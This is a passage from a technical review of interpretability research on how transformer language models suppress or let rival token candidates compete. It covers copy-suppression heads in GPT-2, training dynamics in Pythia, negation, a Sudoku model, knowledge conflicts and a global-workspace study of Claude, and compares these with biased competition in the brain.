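For the third step, they calculated what L10H7 would write if it attended to only one token. For 84.70% of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "their". On real text, when the head gave an earlier token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78.24% of the time.

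For the second step, they tested what the head attends to when the model is about to output a particular token. They used the direction in the residual stream that raises a token's logit as the input to the head's query. For 95.72% of tokens, the best-matching key was the token's own, so a prediction of "love" draws the head's attention to "love" in the context.

The head responds specifically to predictions. A head that matched any two similar vectors could also have produced this result, because GPT-2 small uses the same vectors to read tokens in and to write them out. But when McDougall and colleagues fed the query the model's early representation of a token it had just read, instead of the direction for predicting that token, the match became much weaker.

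The head also suppresses tokens closely related to the attended one. After "private prisons", it lowers the score of "prison", and after "Wrap", it lowers the score of "wrapping". In 42% of the cases on real text, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but not first. In 90% of these, the most suppressed token was a variant of the same word.

### How much of the head this explains

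McDougall and colleagues' main claim is that copy suppression explains 76.9% of what L10H7 does. They got this figure from an ablation that removes everything except copy suppression. At each position, they kept the head's output from only the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the rest with an average. From what remained, they kept only the part that lowered the attended token's own logit.

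They then measured how far the model's predictions moved, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. Let $D_{\text{CS}}$ be the average divergence from the intact model after this ablation, and $D_{\text{mean}}$ the divergence after replacing the head's entire direct effect with its average. The share explained is

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{CS}}}{D_{\text{mean}}} = 76.9\% .$$

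Restricting only which tokens the head reads from gives 95.2%, and restricting only what it writes gives 81.1%.

Explaining 76.9% of a single component's effect on ordinary text is a lot, but the figure depends on the measure. The KL divergence mostly reflects tokens that already have a high probability. Measured by the size of the change in the model's loss on each prediction, the share explained drops to 45%. The restrictions also preserve more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, so 76.9% is not as far above the baseline as it sounds.

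McDougall and colleagues acknowledge a larger gap in their account of the head's query. Their ablation uses the model's predictions to decide which tokens to keep, but leaves the head's attention to those tokens unchanged. To test whether the predictions produce that attention, they recomputed it using only the part of the residual stream that points along each token's output direction. This recovered 25% of the head's effect, or 61% when they also included related words and fitted two correction factors for each token.

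In the names task, the part of the name movers' output that does not point towards "Mary" contributes slightly more to L10H7's bias towards attending to "Mary" than the part that does. McDougall and colleagues do not know what this other part represents. It probably does not indicate a second function. In most of the worst failures, the head was attending to a capitalised word, which looks like copy suppression that their simplified query missed. But the head's attention clearly depends on something besides the strength of a prediction.

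### Negative feedback or competition?

In copy suppression, a candidate seems to lose some of its score because it is itself strong, whereas in biased competition a stimulus loses influence because a rival is strong.

The evidence for this comes from experiments that changed the input to the two negative name movers, L10H7 and L11H10. These heads normally attend more to "Mary" than to the first "John". When McDougall and colleagues replaced the name movers' contribution to that input with one from sentences that used three unrelated names, both heads attended almost equally to the two names. When the researchers instead amplified one name mover's output, both heads attended more to "Mary". This held even when they amplified only the part of the output that points towards "Mary", so the strength of the prediction affects the suppression, although the query also depends on other information.

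L10H7's correction resembles the negative feedback in a thermostat, which turns the heating down when a room gets too warm, so that the temperature falls. Unlike a thermostat, L10H7 cannot change what it responds to, the prediction from earlier layers, so there is no closed loop within a single pass. But its correction also opposes the signal that triggered it and has a similar stabilising effect. When researchers remove the name movers, the support for "Mary" falls and so does the suppression of "Mary". McDougall and colleagues found that this drop in suppression accounts for 39% of the model's recovery from the damage.

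Simple equations show how different this is from mutual suppression. Suppose that two candidates have scores $x$ and $y$. In self-correction, each loses a fraction $c$ of its own score, while in mutual suppression each loses a fraction $c$ of its rival's. The gaps between them become

$$\text{self-correction: } (1-c)(x-y), \qquad \text{mutual suppression: } (1+c)(x-y).$$

With scores of 6 and 4 and $c = 0.25$, self-correction leaves 4.5 and 3, and mutual suppression leaves 5 and 2.5. Self-correction therefore makes the choice less decisive by shrinking the gap from 2 to 1.5, while mutual suppression makes it more decisive by widening the gap to 2.5.

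Strong support for "Mary" might reduce how much L10H7 suppresses "John". The head suppresses the tokens it attends to, and the more of its attention "Mary" draws, the less remains for "John". McDougall and colleagues did not measure whether "John" benefits. If it does, strengthening one candidate would help its rival, which is the opposite of what happens in biased competition.

Of the two negative name movers, only L10H7 influences the other, L11H10, which is in the next layer. When L10H7 lowers a token's logit, L11H10 has less of a prediction to suppress. If L10H7 is missing, L11H10 partly compensates.

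A model may learn to weaken its own leading prediction because it would otherwise be overconfident. L10H7's output flattens the distribution over next tokens and reduces a measure of overconfidence, while most heads do the reverse. McDougall and colleagues consider preventing overconfidence only one of several explanations. The head might instead exist to cancel crude copying by early layers, with better-calibrated confidence as a side effect.

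Results from a much smaller model suggest that such heads do not always reduce confidence. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained a one-layer transformer with two heads to sort lists of ten numbers. When neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists were close together, one head learned to copy the next number, and the other learned to lower the scores of the numbers it attended to. Averaging out the second head's output did not change the model's accuracy, but it made the predictions slightly less confident. A suppressive head can raise confidence if it subtracts more from the scores of the wrong numbers than from the score of the right one.

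These two heads are in the same layer, so the second cannot read the first's prediction. Its suppression therefore cannot be a response to an overconfident prediction, even though its weights look much like L10H7's. To tell whether a suppressive head corrects a prediction, researchers need to change the prediction and see whether the suppression changes too.

### Suppression arrives late in training

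Pythia is a family of open language models with 154 public snapshots of each model, taken throughout training. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, ran the names task on these snapshots and found that the models get worse at it before they improve. In the version with 160 million parameters, accuracy in choosing between the two names starts near 50%, falls to 31.7% at step 2,000 of 143,000, and later climbs to almost 100%. The model's general ability to predict text improves steadily during the dip. Accuracy also dipped in all nine additional training runs, which varied the random seed, the starting weights or the order of the data.

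At the low point, some heads copy the repeated name into the output. Dahiya and Blondin selected heads whose removal helped on one set of prompts, then, on another set, replaced those heads' outputs with averages. This raised the logit difference by 0.80 in the 160-million-parameter model and by smaller amounts in two larger ones. When the researchers changed only the name that these heads read at the first "John", the heads supported the new name, which shows that they copy whichever name is there.

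The head that later fixes the problem is hardly active at this stage. In the finished 160-million-parameter model, it gives the second "John" 93% of its attention at the final position and strongly lowers the logit for "John". At step 2,000, it gives that token less than 1% of its attention and has almost no direct effect on the logit. By step 3,000, the share is 85%.

Dahiya and Blondin then took the finished head's weights and put them into the model at its low point, leaving everything else as it was. The transplant reversed the model's average preference at all three sizes:

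| Parameters | Logit difference at the low point | After the transplant | Share of the total improvement | Accuracy after the transplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | −0.753 | 0.849 | 35.3% | 68.7% |
| 410 million | −0.702 | 1.876 | 67.9% | 89.3% |
| 1 billion | −0.543 | 0.984 | 40.5% | 81.0% |

The fourth column compares the gain from the transplant with the gain over the rest of training. In the smallest model, the logit difference eventually rises by 4.54 to 3.790. The transplant accounts for 1.60 of that rise, so the other 2.94 must come from changes elsewhere. Even in the finished model, replacing the suppressing head's output with its average leaves accuracy at 78%.

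Dahiya and Blondin leave open whether suppression develops to correct excessive copying. Suppression might become useful only once other heads copy the repeated name, or the training data might happen to teach copying first. To test these explanations, someone would need to change how copying develops during training and see whether suppression changes with it.

The finished head also seems to have a different target from L10H7. It attends to the second "John" although the model favours "Mary", whereas L10H7 attends to the favoured name. It therefore probably responds more to repetition than to the strength of the prediction. If so, it is closer to an S-inhibition head that writes directly to the output than to a thermostat. It suppresses the losing candidate, as in biased competition, but evidence for "Mary" does not appear to cause the suppression.

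### Weaker suppression in larger models

Copy suppression seems to matter less as models grow. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) measured it in six fully trained Pythia models. The measurements used the two heads in each model whose weights best fitted McDougall and colleagues' description. At 410 million parameters, these heads lowered the logit difference by about 1.1, or 25% of its final value. At 12 billion, they lowered it by only 0.2, or about 5%.

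Gupta and colleagues also confirmed that the suppression depends on the prediction. They removed the heads that retrieve the right name, starting with the most important. In the 410-million-parameter model, removing ten almost eliminated the suppression. In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, removing ten eliminated 0.32 of the 0.41 logits of suppression. The suppression also weakened when they blocked the retrieval heads' output only from reaching the suppressive heads, so the suppressive heads respond directly to that output.

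If damage to the retrieval heads removes 0.5 logits of direct support for the right name in the small model, reduced suppression restores about 73% of the loss. In the 12-billion-parameter model, it restores little more than 10%. A small model may therefore tolerate damage from compression that a larger one would not.

The trend across model sizes is uneven, however. In a separate test with somewhat greater damage, the model with 410 million parameters recovered 0.58 logits through reduced suppression, but the models with 1 and 1.4 billion recovered essentially none. Some of the apparent decline could also come from counting only two heads per model. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and suggested that larger models spread the behaviour over more heads.

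Gupta and colleagues propose that small models need more suppression because their middle layers overshoot. In the four smaller Pythia models, the preference for the right name over the wrong one peaks before the last layer and then falls, while in the two largest it is highest at the last layer. The overshoot and the suppression also broadly change together during training. These results fit negative feedback well, but nobody has reduced the overshoot during training to see whether less suppression develops. The overshoot also disappears when the right name is compared with the average of all other tokens instead of with the wrong name.

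### When the text says "not"

A prompt can also explicitly exclude some answers. For the prompt "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", a model could promote animals in general and then lower the scores of amphibians, or it could build a representation of "not an amphibian" that directly promotes suitable animals, such as mammals. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) calls these mechanisms suppression and construction, and finds both in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

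They first located the attention layers that affect accuracy on negated prompts. Disabling attention around layer 14 of Llama sharply reduced this accuracy. They then translated the output of the middle attention layers into the tokens it most promoted or suppressed, and had another language model judge whether these tokens were related to the prompt. When the prompt excluded gases, for example, the attention output promoted "solid". In more than 80% of examples, at least one of the ten most promoted tokens fitted the negated phrase. In more than 30%, at least one of the ten most suppressed tokens was related to the original concept.

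Zhou and colleagues conclude that construction plays the larger part. Their percentages measure how often each process leaves a recognisable trace, not how much it changes the answer. But when they examined individual features in later layers, the promoted tokens again made more sense than the suppressed ones.

Because of the final softmax, raising the score for "mammal" makes "frog" less likely, even if the score for "frog" stays the same. The output probabilities alone therefore cannot show whether the score for "mammal" rose or the score for "frog" fell.

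*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by testing eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, with questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?". When a model had answered the ordinary question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model.

When Gemma 3 12B, the model studied most closely, answers such a question well, heads that normally retrieve "Madrid" attend less to "Spain". Other heads strengthen the general category, here cities, and neurons in the MLPs promote particular members of it, such as "Paris". In one retrieval head, attention to words like "Spain" falls from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model succeeds, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it fails.

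The retrieval heads normally raise the score of "Madrid", and "not" makes them raise it less. Yoon and colleagues call this suppression, but these heads are not suppressive in the strict sense, because they do not directly lower the score of "Madrid" the way L10H7 lowers the score of "love".

Promoting an alternative also seems to have a larger effect than weakening the original. Yoon and colleagues strengthened each change on questions where the model had wrongly repeated its answer. Removing what the selected heads read from words like "Spain" changed 5.1% of the answers, while doubling the changes in the selected neurons changed 41.4%.

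The correction does not grow enough to offset a more confident original answer, so models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma to make a larger shift under negation when its original answer was more confident. The share of answers that changed under negation rose from 58% to 97% on questions from the benchmark used for training, and from 47% to 85% on five other benchmarks.

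The two candidates also do not seem to suppress each other. The word "not" weakens one and strengthens the other through separate components. The neurons that promote alternatives also tend to favour the same few answers whatever the original was. If they favour "Paris", for example, they may help when the model is asked for a city that is not the capital of Spain, but hinder it when asked for one that is not the capital of France.

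### Digits already on the board

In Sudoku, no digit may appear twice in a row, column or box, so the rules determine exactly what to exclude. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million puzzles, and it then solved 97.5% of new ones. Each possible move, such as a 7 in a particular cell, is a separate token, so the model has 729 candidates, most of which are illegal at any given moment.

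Many heads in the middle layers attend mainly to one row, column or box, or to a group of three. If a column already contains a 7, the corresponding head lowers the logit of a 7 in every cell of that column. If it doesn't, the head raises it. Kniazev and Fijalkow replaced the outputs of three such heads with averages and measured the logits of illegal moves:

| Region the head covers | Change in its own region | Change in a similar region elsewhere |
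|---|---|---|
| Columns 4 to 6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| Rows 7 to 9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| Central box | +0.94 | −0.11 |

Each head evidently suppresses illegal moves in its own part of the board, which is more like filtering than competition. The suppression depends on which digits are there, and these results give no evidence that it depends on how highly the model scores a move. It also runs only one way, since a 7 already on the board rules out other 7s in its row, but those moves cannot weaken the existing 7.

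Moves in Sudoku can compete, because two empty cells in the same row may both seem able to take the 7 when only one can be right. A solver could make such moves suppress each other until one wins. The heads that Kniazev and Fijalkow describe respond to digits already placed, so they don't show whether this model does anything similar.

There is a small hint of competition between moves in the model's final MLP. When only one digit can go in a cell, one or two dedicated neurons raise the logits of all nine digits in that cell by nearly the same amount. This makes the model fill that cell next but doesn't select the digit, since earlier layers have usually ranked the right one first.

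Kniazev and Fijalkow tested these neurons on boards with two such cells, where the model could fill either one. They took the neurons for the cell that the model was about to fill and set their activity to an average. The logit of the correct move there fell by 11.4, and its probability by 0.59. Most of that probability went to the other cell, whose own logit rose by only 0.66, so nearly all of the shift came from normalization in the final softmax.

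The neurons write almost nothing directly against other cells, so the rise of 0.66 may come from the rescaling of the residual stream just before the model computes its logits. It could still mean that the leading move had been slightly weakening its rival. Kniazev and Fijalkow disabled only the leading cell's neurons, so they couldn't tell whether the effect is mutual. To test that, they would also have to disable the other cell's neurons and see whether the leading move gains.

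## Whether rival candidates inside a model suppress each other

Conflicts between a model's memory and its prompt offer a simpler test of mutual suppression than Sudoku does, because each candidate has its own source of support. Suppose a prompt begins "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian" and ends with "The official language of Australia is" for the model to complete. The model's training supports "English", while the prompt supports "Indonesian". An experimenter could in principle weaken either source and measure how the candidate supported by the other source changes inside the model.

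### A stored fact against a false statement

*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) re-examined two earlier accounts of these conflicts. In 2023, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick had found that some heads in Pythia-1.4B favour the stored fact while others favour the text, and that weakening a head that favours the fact makes factual answers rarer. In 2024, Ortu and colleagues found similar heads in GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B. They described the conflict as a competition between a mechanism that recalls facts and one that copies from the text. In their account, heads favour the fact by suppressing the false word.

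In GPT-2 small, the two heads that most favour the fact, L10H7 and L11H10, also lower the score of "Mary" in the names task. "Mary" is the right answer there, so these heads cannot be suppressing only errors. Campregher and colleagues therefore compared two explanations, that the heads suppress words the model treats as false and that they suppress copying in general.

They first confirmed that the two heads matter by scaling the heads' attention to the false word. Unaltered, GPT-2 gave the stored fact on 412 of 10,000 prompts. It did so on 65 when they set this attention to zero, and on 5,274 when they multiplied it by ten. When they made the same changes to randomly chosen heads in the same layers, the model still mostly repeated the false statement.

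They then replaced every false statement with a true one, so that the model's memory and the text supported the same answer. If the heads suppressed only falsehoods, strengthening them should have had no effect, but it made the model less accurate. GPT-2's accuracy fell below 90% at five times the normal attention and below 70% at ten times. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70%, and its wrong answers were mostly "the" or "also". The heads evidently suppress copying in general, which favors the true answer only when the text is false.

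Suppressing the false word doesn't seem to help GPT-2 recall the fact much. In 62% of the prompts, the right answer was part of the subject's name, as in a question about who makes the Honda Civic. With ten times the normal attention, GPT-2 answered 71% of these prompts correctly, but only 23% of the others. In 45% of the others, it produced neither the fact nor the false word. If the false word had been suppressing a strong memory, one would expect GPT-2 to produce the fact more often. But a tenfold change is crude and may have disrupted the model in other ways.

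Campregher and colleagues also varied the form of the false statement while keeping the sentence to be completed the same. When the two no longer had the same grammatical form, the number of factual answers from the unaltered model rose from 412 to 2,186. The researchers suggest that the mismatch makes it less clear that the model should copy. Weaker support for the copied answer would lead to more factual answers if the two candidates suppressed each other, but the final softmax alone would have the same effect.

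### What a fall in probability can show

An equation for how models take up outside evidence shows why the output is so uninformative here. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied what happens when a tool or a user proposes an answer to a problem. Let $q(y)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$ before the proposal, and $p(y)$ the probability afterwards. Their equation is

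$$p(y) \propto q(y)^{\,1+a}\, e^{\phi(y)},$$

where $\phi$ is zero for every answer except the proposed one, and $a$ sets how much the model's earlier preferences count. For an ideal Bayesian reasoner, $a$ is zero.

One of their examples is $4 \times 28 + 15$, which equals 127. A model might initially give 127 a probability of 0.5, 137 a probability of 0.3, and all other answers a combined 0.2. A calculator then returns 137, which multiplies the weight of 137 by four. With $a = 0$, the weights become 0.5, 1.2 and 0.2, and dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0.26, 0.63 and 0.11. The probability of 127 has almost halved, although its weight is unchanged.

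Dividing the weights of all the other answers by four and leaving the weight of 137 unchanged would have given the same probabilities. Researchers therefore have to look at how the model represents each candidate before the final softmax.

### Promotion and suppression inside the model

Kawada and Kellis did this in Llama-3.1-8B, using arithmetic problems on which the model tends to make a particular mistake. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final readout to its intermediate layers, to rank every token at each layer. When the prompt proposed no answer, the usual mistake ranked first at the output on 48.3% of problems and the right answer on 13.0%. When the prompt proposed the usual mistake, that mistake ranked first on 97.7%.

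To separate promotion from suppression, the study compared 896 pairs of prompts that differed only in which wrong number they proposed. Proposing the usual mistake improved its rank by at most 3.24 on a logarithmic scale, or more than a thousandfold. The rank of the right answer changed by at most 0.36, or slightly more than twofold. The maximum effect of promotion was therefore nine times that of suppression on the logarithmic scale.

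This is good evidence that the model mainly builds up the proposed answer. But both prompts in each pair proposed a wrong number, so if every proposal suppresses the correct answer, that effect would cancel out when the prompts are compared. A token can also lose rank because others overtake it, so even the small change may not be suppression.

Another of their measurements is harder to explain by promotion alone. On 108 problems chosen because the model's behaviour varied, the usual mistake led the right answer by 2.99 in log odds, about 20 to 1, when the prompt proposed no answer. When the prompt proposed a different wrong number, the lead fell to 2.09, about 8 to 1. Promoting a third candidate should leave the ratio between the other two unchanged, as it does in a softmax or in the 1999 cortical equation without decay.

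The third candidate might have suppressed the stronger of its two rivals more than the weaker one, but the exponent $1+a$ in Kawada and Kellis's equation could also explain the result. In all nine models they measured on arithmetic, this exponent was between 0.20 and 0.65, so a proposal shrinks the model's earlier preferences. With an exponent of 0.5, a lead of 20 to 1 becomes about 4.5 to 1. If this explains the result, each candidate loses or keeps weight according to its own earlier strength, which is closer to self-correction than to mutual suppression.

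The balance between promotion and suppression also differs between models. Kawada and Kellis placed the same number in the same part of the prompt but attributed it to an unrelated problem. In Llama, this reduced the boost to the number's log probability from 2.136 to 0.094. In Qwen3-8B, the boost was 1.494 when the number was attributed to the unrelated problem and only 0.179 when it was proposed as the answer. Kawada and Kellis interpret this as Qwen often suppressing proposed answers, so the ninefold figure describes Llama and not transformers in general.

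### Signals that meet at the same position

In V4, two stimuli interact most when they share a receptive field. In *Shared Relations, Specific Choices*, Shu (2026) sent two signals either to the same position or to different ones in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, which is one way to look for a similar effect in transformers. Some prompts stated two facts, such as that Lina is red and Niko is blue, and asked about one of them. Others tested grammatical agreement.

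Shu added vectors representing two factors, such as the two colours, and measured the logit difference $m$ between the possible answers. Each factor could take two values, marked here as plus and minus, so there were four combinations. The interaction between the factors is

$$I = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(m_{++} - m_{+-} - m_{-+} + m_{--}\right),$$

which is zero if their effects simply add. In all 18 comparisons, covering three models, two tasks and three depths, the interaction was larger when both vectors arrived at the same position.

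This resembles the receptive-field result in that two signals interact more when they share a location. However, Shu measured only the size of the interaction, not its sign, so the result doesn't show whether the signals strengthened or weakened each other. The differences were also tiny, on the order of millionths of a logit, whereas adding a second bar in the 1999 recordings could change a neuron's firing rate by a fifth or more.

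Some interaction is also inevitable in a transformer. Before a layer reads the residual stream, the model rescales the vector at each position to a standard length. Suppose that length is 1, and a position contains only a vector of length 3. If a second vector of length 4 is added at right angles to it, their sum has length 5. Either vector alone would contribute 1 after rescaling, but together the first contributes 0.6 and the second 0.8.

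Each vector has weakened the other, much as two stimuli do under divisive normalization. But this would happen to any two vectors at right angles, including two that support the same answer, and it doesn't change the ratio between them. A real residual stream also contains much other information, so adding one more vector changes its length much less. To show competition between facts, an experimenter would have to find that rival facts weaken each other more than unrelated ones do, and that the question shifts the balance towards the relevant fact.

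Another of Shu's experiments suggests that irrelevant facts need not weaken at all. The prompts gave each entity a colour and a shape, but the question was about only one of these. In the middle layers, Shu measured how much of the variation associated with two colours, or with two shapes, depended on their combination rather than on either alone. In GPT-2 this share was 41% when the question was about that kind of attribute and 42% when it was about the other. In the two larger models, the shares also differed by less than one percentage point. These results give no sign that the models filter out the irrelevant attribute, although a share could stay the same while the whole signal weakened.

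The effect of a signal can reverse when the wording of the prompt changes. Shu added the same vector, representing how two attributes relate, to Qwen2.5 at the same strength in two sets of prompts. It slightly favoured the right answer in one set and the wrong answer in the other. Whether a vector suppresses a candidate in a transformer can depend on the layers that process it, whereas an inhibitory neuron in the owl's midbrain has a much more stable role.

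### Features that rarely occur together

If two candidates suppress each other, one should tend to be weak when the other is strong. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, looked for this pattern in Gemma-2-2B, using sparse autoencoders to break its activations into features. The prompts were 200 factual questions on which the model's answers varied a lot between attempts and 200 on which they were more consistent. For each pair of features, Harshavardhan calculated the correlation between their activations across the questions.

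The most negative correlations were stronger for the uncertain questions, with significant differences at layers 0 and 12 of the 13 layers tested. Harshavardhan calls the pairs with these correlations rivals and suggests that they suppress each other when the model is unsure.

The correlations don't establish that rival candidates suppress each other, because the mix of questions can produce a negative correlation by itself. Suppose half of 100 questions are about cities and half are about actors. A feature that responds to cities and another that responds to actors will have a perfect negative correlation across the questions, even if neither affects the other. The autoencoder can also contribute to the correlation, because it is trained to describe each activation with few features.

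The result at layer 0 makes suppression less likely as a general explanation. Harshavardhan places this stage before any attention or MLP processing. If so, the model has not yet done any computation through which one feature could inhibit another.

Harshavardhan also intervened on 20 rival pairs at layer 10, adding a vector that pointed towards one feature and away from the other. This changed the model's output on 20% of uncertain questions, compared with 14% for a random vector, and had a larger effect than the random vector in 15 of the 20 pairs. The features may therefore influence what the model writes. But the vector itself pushes one feature up and the other down, so the experiment doesn't show whether the features suppress each other inside the model.

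A better test would be to strengthen only the first feature, measure the second in a later layer on the same question, and then swap their roles. Mysore and Knudsen's evidence from owls is strong because it also came from an intervention.

### A limited workspace in a language model

The most suggestive evidence of competition comes from research on global workspace theory, a different theory of the brain. It holds that many specialised processes run in parallel outside awareness, and that a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of them. The workspace has limited room, so its potential contents compete for entry. In the neural version of the theory, the winner enters by "ignition", a sudden, self-amplifying rise in activity about a quarter of a second after a stimulus.

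Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They began with a way to find words that a model is ready to use, whether or not it goes on to write them. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated the average effect of a small change in the residual stream on the final layer:

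$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}} .$$

The average covers 1,000 prompts, every position $t$, and every position $t'$ from $t$ onwards. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's usual readout gives a score for each word in the vocabulary. Each word has a corresponding direction in the residual stream. The J-space consists of activations that combine a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25.

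The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations, but it affects what the model reports. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "Soccer" appeared in the J-space just before the model named it. After they swapped the directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

They also changed the task while keeping the text the same, which the S-inhibition experiments did not do. Before the model read a passage, they asked it either to predict the next word or to name a property of the text, such as the next word's part of speech. In one passage, the word "adjective" appeared in the J-space at three positions when the model was asked for the part of speech and at none when it was asked for the next word, even though it predicted an adjective in both cases.

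A task signal therefore changes what the model represents while it reads, as top-down bias does in the brain. The model could also keep a task in the J-space while doing something unrelated. When it had to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" was the leading word across a range of layers. This is closer to an attentional template than anything in the names task. But the task signal did not have to favour one of two rivals in either experiment.

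### Blending two countries

To create a direct conflict, Gurnee and colleagues fed Sonnet 4.5 words that were mixtures of two country names. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", they replaced the vector for the country with

$$(1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\, e_A ,$$

where $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the model's input vectors for the two names. They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, and varied $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. At each layer they measured how far the activation had moved from its value for pure B (0) to its value for pure A (1).

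In the early layers, the activation followed the mixture roughly in proportion. From about layer 38 onwards (layers are numbered by percentage of the model's depth), it stayed near one end until $\alpha$ passed a threshold, then switched sharply to the other. Even with the most ambiguous mixtures, the later layers usually represented one country or the other, and which one depended on the sentence.

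This looks like the delayed selection in the monkey search experiments, except that it happens over layers instead of milliseconds. The switch also makes the later layers look more like neurons that alternate between two stimuli than neurons that average them.

Mutual suppression could cause such a switch, but so could one component with a steep response. The function $1/(1+e^{-20(\alpha-0.5)})$ turns an $\alpha$ of 0.4 into 0.12 and an $\alpha$ of 0.6 into 0.88, although it contains no rivals that could inhibit each other. A model that has learned to recognise country names might simply assign an unfamiliar vector to the nearest name.

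The design cannot separate these explanations, because raising $\alpha$ adds evidence for A and removes the same proportion of the evidence for B. The measurement has the same limitation, because moving towards A along the line between A and B means moving away from B. A test of suppression would keep the amount of B fixed, add increasing amounts of A, and measure the representation of B separately. The monkey experiments do keep the second picture on the screen at full strength.

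### New words replacing old ones

Gurnee and colleagues estimated the capacity of the J-space by giving the model lists of 80 words. At each comma, they counted a word from the list as present if it ranked among the top 25 in the J-space at any layer in the workspace range (about layers 38 to 92). When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present, however long the list became. Only one or two were present at any single layer.

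Related words behaved very differently. After reading only "shark", the model had "whale", "fish" and "ocean" in its J-space. Within the first few items of a list from one category, nearly all 80 words were present, including ones the model had not yet read. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model represents the shared category through many of its members instead of remembering each item. The limit therefore seems to apply more to the number of unrelated ideas than to the number of words.

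When the category changed, the old words quickly disappeared from the J-space. After eight animals, a single colour was enough for colours to dominate it. In lists of four 20-word blocks, each category appeared at the start of its block and was gone within a few words of the next block starting. Words lasted much longer when the category stayed the same, so the new category, and not just the passage of time, seems to remove them.

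This is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing rivals displacing one another, but counting by rank may exaggerate the displacement. Suppose "shark" has a score of 5 and ranks tenth. If the first colour raises 30 lower-ranked colour words to a score of 6, "shark" falls to fortieth and drops out of the count, although its score is still 5. Gurnee and colleagues got similar results with other cut-offs, but any cut-off based on rank has this problem. Comparing the strength of the "shark" direction before and after the first colour would be more informative.

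The displacement also affects only the new position. The animal words keep their own vectors, as tokens that lose attention do.

Gurnee and colleagues found that the model could represent two concepts when told to, even at the same position. It had more difficulty with a multi-step arithmetic problem when it also had to represent another concept. The limit may therefore depend on how demanding the tasks are, not only on how many concepts the model represents.

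### Whether entry is competitive

Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who have both worked on global workspace theory for decades, responded to these findings in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*. They welcomed the similarities but wrote that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated". In their view, besides a limited capacity, the theory requires that contents enter in an all-or-none way and that one content can keep another out.

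They proposed three tests. Researchers could show a model an image at gradually increasing contrast and check whether its J-space representation switches on suddenly while earlier layers respond in proportion. They could present a stimulus exactly at the threshold and see whether the outcomes fall into two groups. Or they could ask the model to hold two concepts at once and check whether they interfere with each other.

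Gurnee and colleagues were still revising their paper at the time, partly in response to these questions. Dehaene and Naccache added notes saying that the experiment with blended countries shows a rapid change to an all-or-none representation, and that the arithmetic result points to a limited capacity. They still consider it unclear whether the limits resemble those of the human workspace. Gurnee and colleagues say they observed only some degree of competition for access.

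The third test matters most for biased competition because it is the only one that requires two rivals. A single image can switch on suddenly without suppressing anything. Each rival would also have to interfere with the other. If the model does worse at arithmetic while thinking about citrus fruits, harder arithmetic should weaken its representation of citrus fruits.

Dehaene and Naccache also describe an experiment on deliberately avoiding an answer, which Gurnee and colleagues ran at their suggestion. The model read a passage that mentioned croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower but never named France. It then had to name either the implied country or a different one. After the "France" direction was removed from the early part of the workspace, the model could still name France when asked for the implied country, but it wrongly named France about five times as often when asked for a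 different one.

The model apparently needs an active representation of "France" to avoid saying it. This resembles a template for rejection in human visual search, and it complicates the idea that suppression means a weaker representation. A candidate can be strongly represented in the middle of the network because the model is about to reject it. Removing the same direction from later layers made "France" less likely under both instructions, as expected if the later representation supports saying the word.

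The J-space may not be where all rival answers compete. Kawada and Kellis tested Llama-3.1-8B on 60 arithmetic problems, and it adopted a proposed wrong answer 28 times. They then replaced parts of its activations with those from runs in which it had not adopted the proposal. Replacing the J-space part changed none of the 28 answers, while replacing everything else stopped the model from adopting the proposal in all 28 cases. They found a similar pattern in Qwen3-8B.

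These models are much smaller than Sonnet 4.5 and the task is different, so the results do not contradict the experiment with "Soccer" and "Rugby". The division also depends on the method. When Kawada and Kellis described the same Llama activations with the 25 strongest features from a sparse autoencoder, swapping those features reduced the adoptions from 28 to 7.

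## Networks built with inhibition or feedback

Researchers can also build inhibition or feedback into a network and test whether it behaves more like an animal paying attention. If it does, the added mechanism is enough to produce the effect, given the rest of the design and the training. Testing whether the mechanism is necessary requires removing it and, ideally, retraining the network without it. Neither experiment shows that brains or ordinary transformers use the same mechanism, because different designs can produce the same behaviour.

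### Whether vision transformers select or only group

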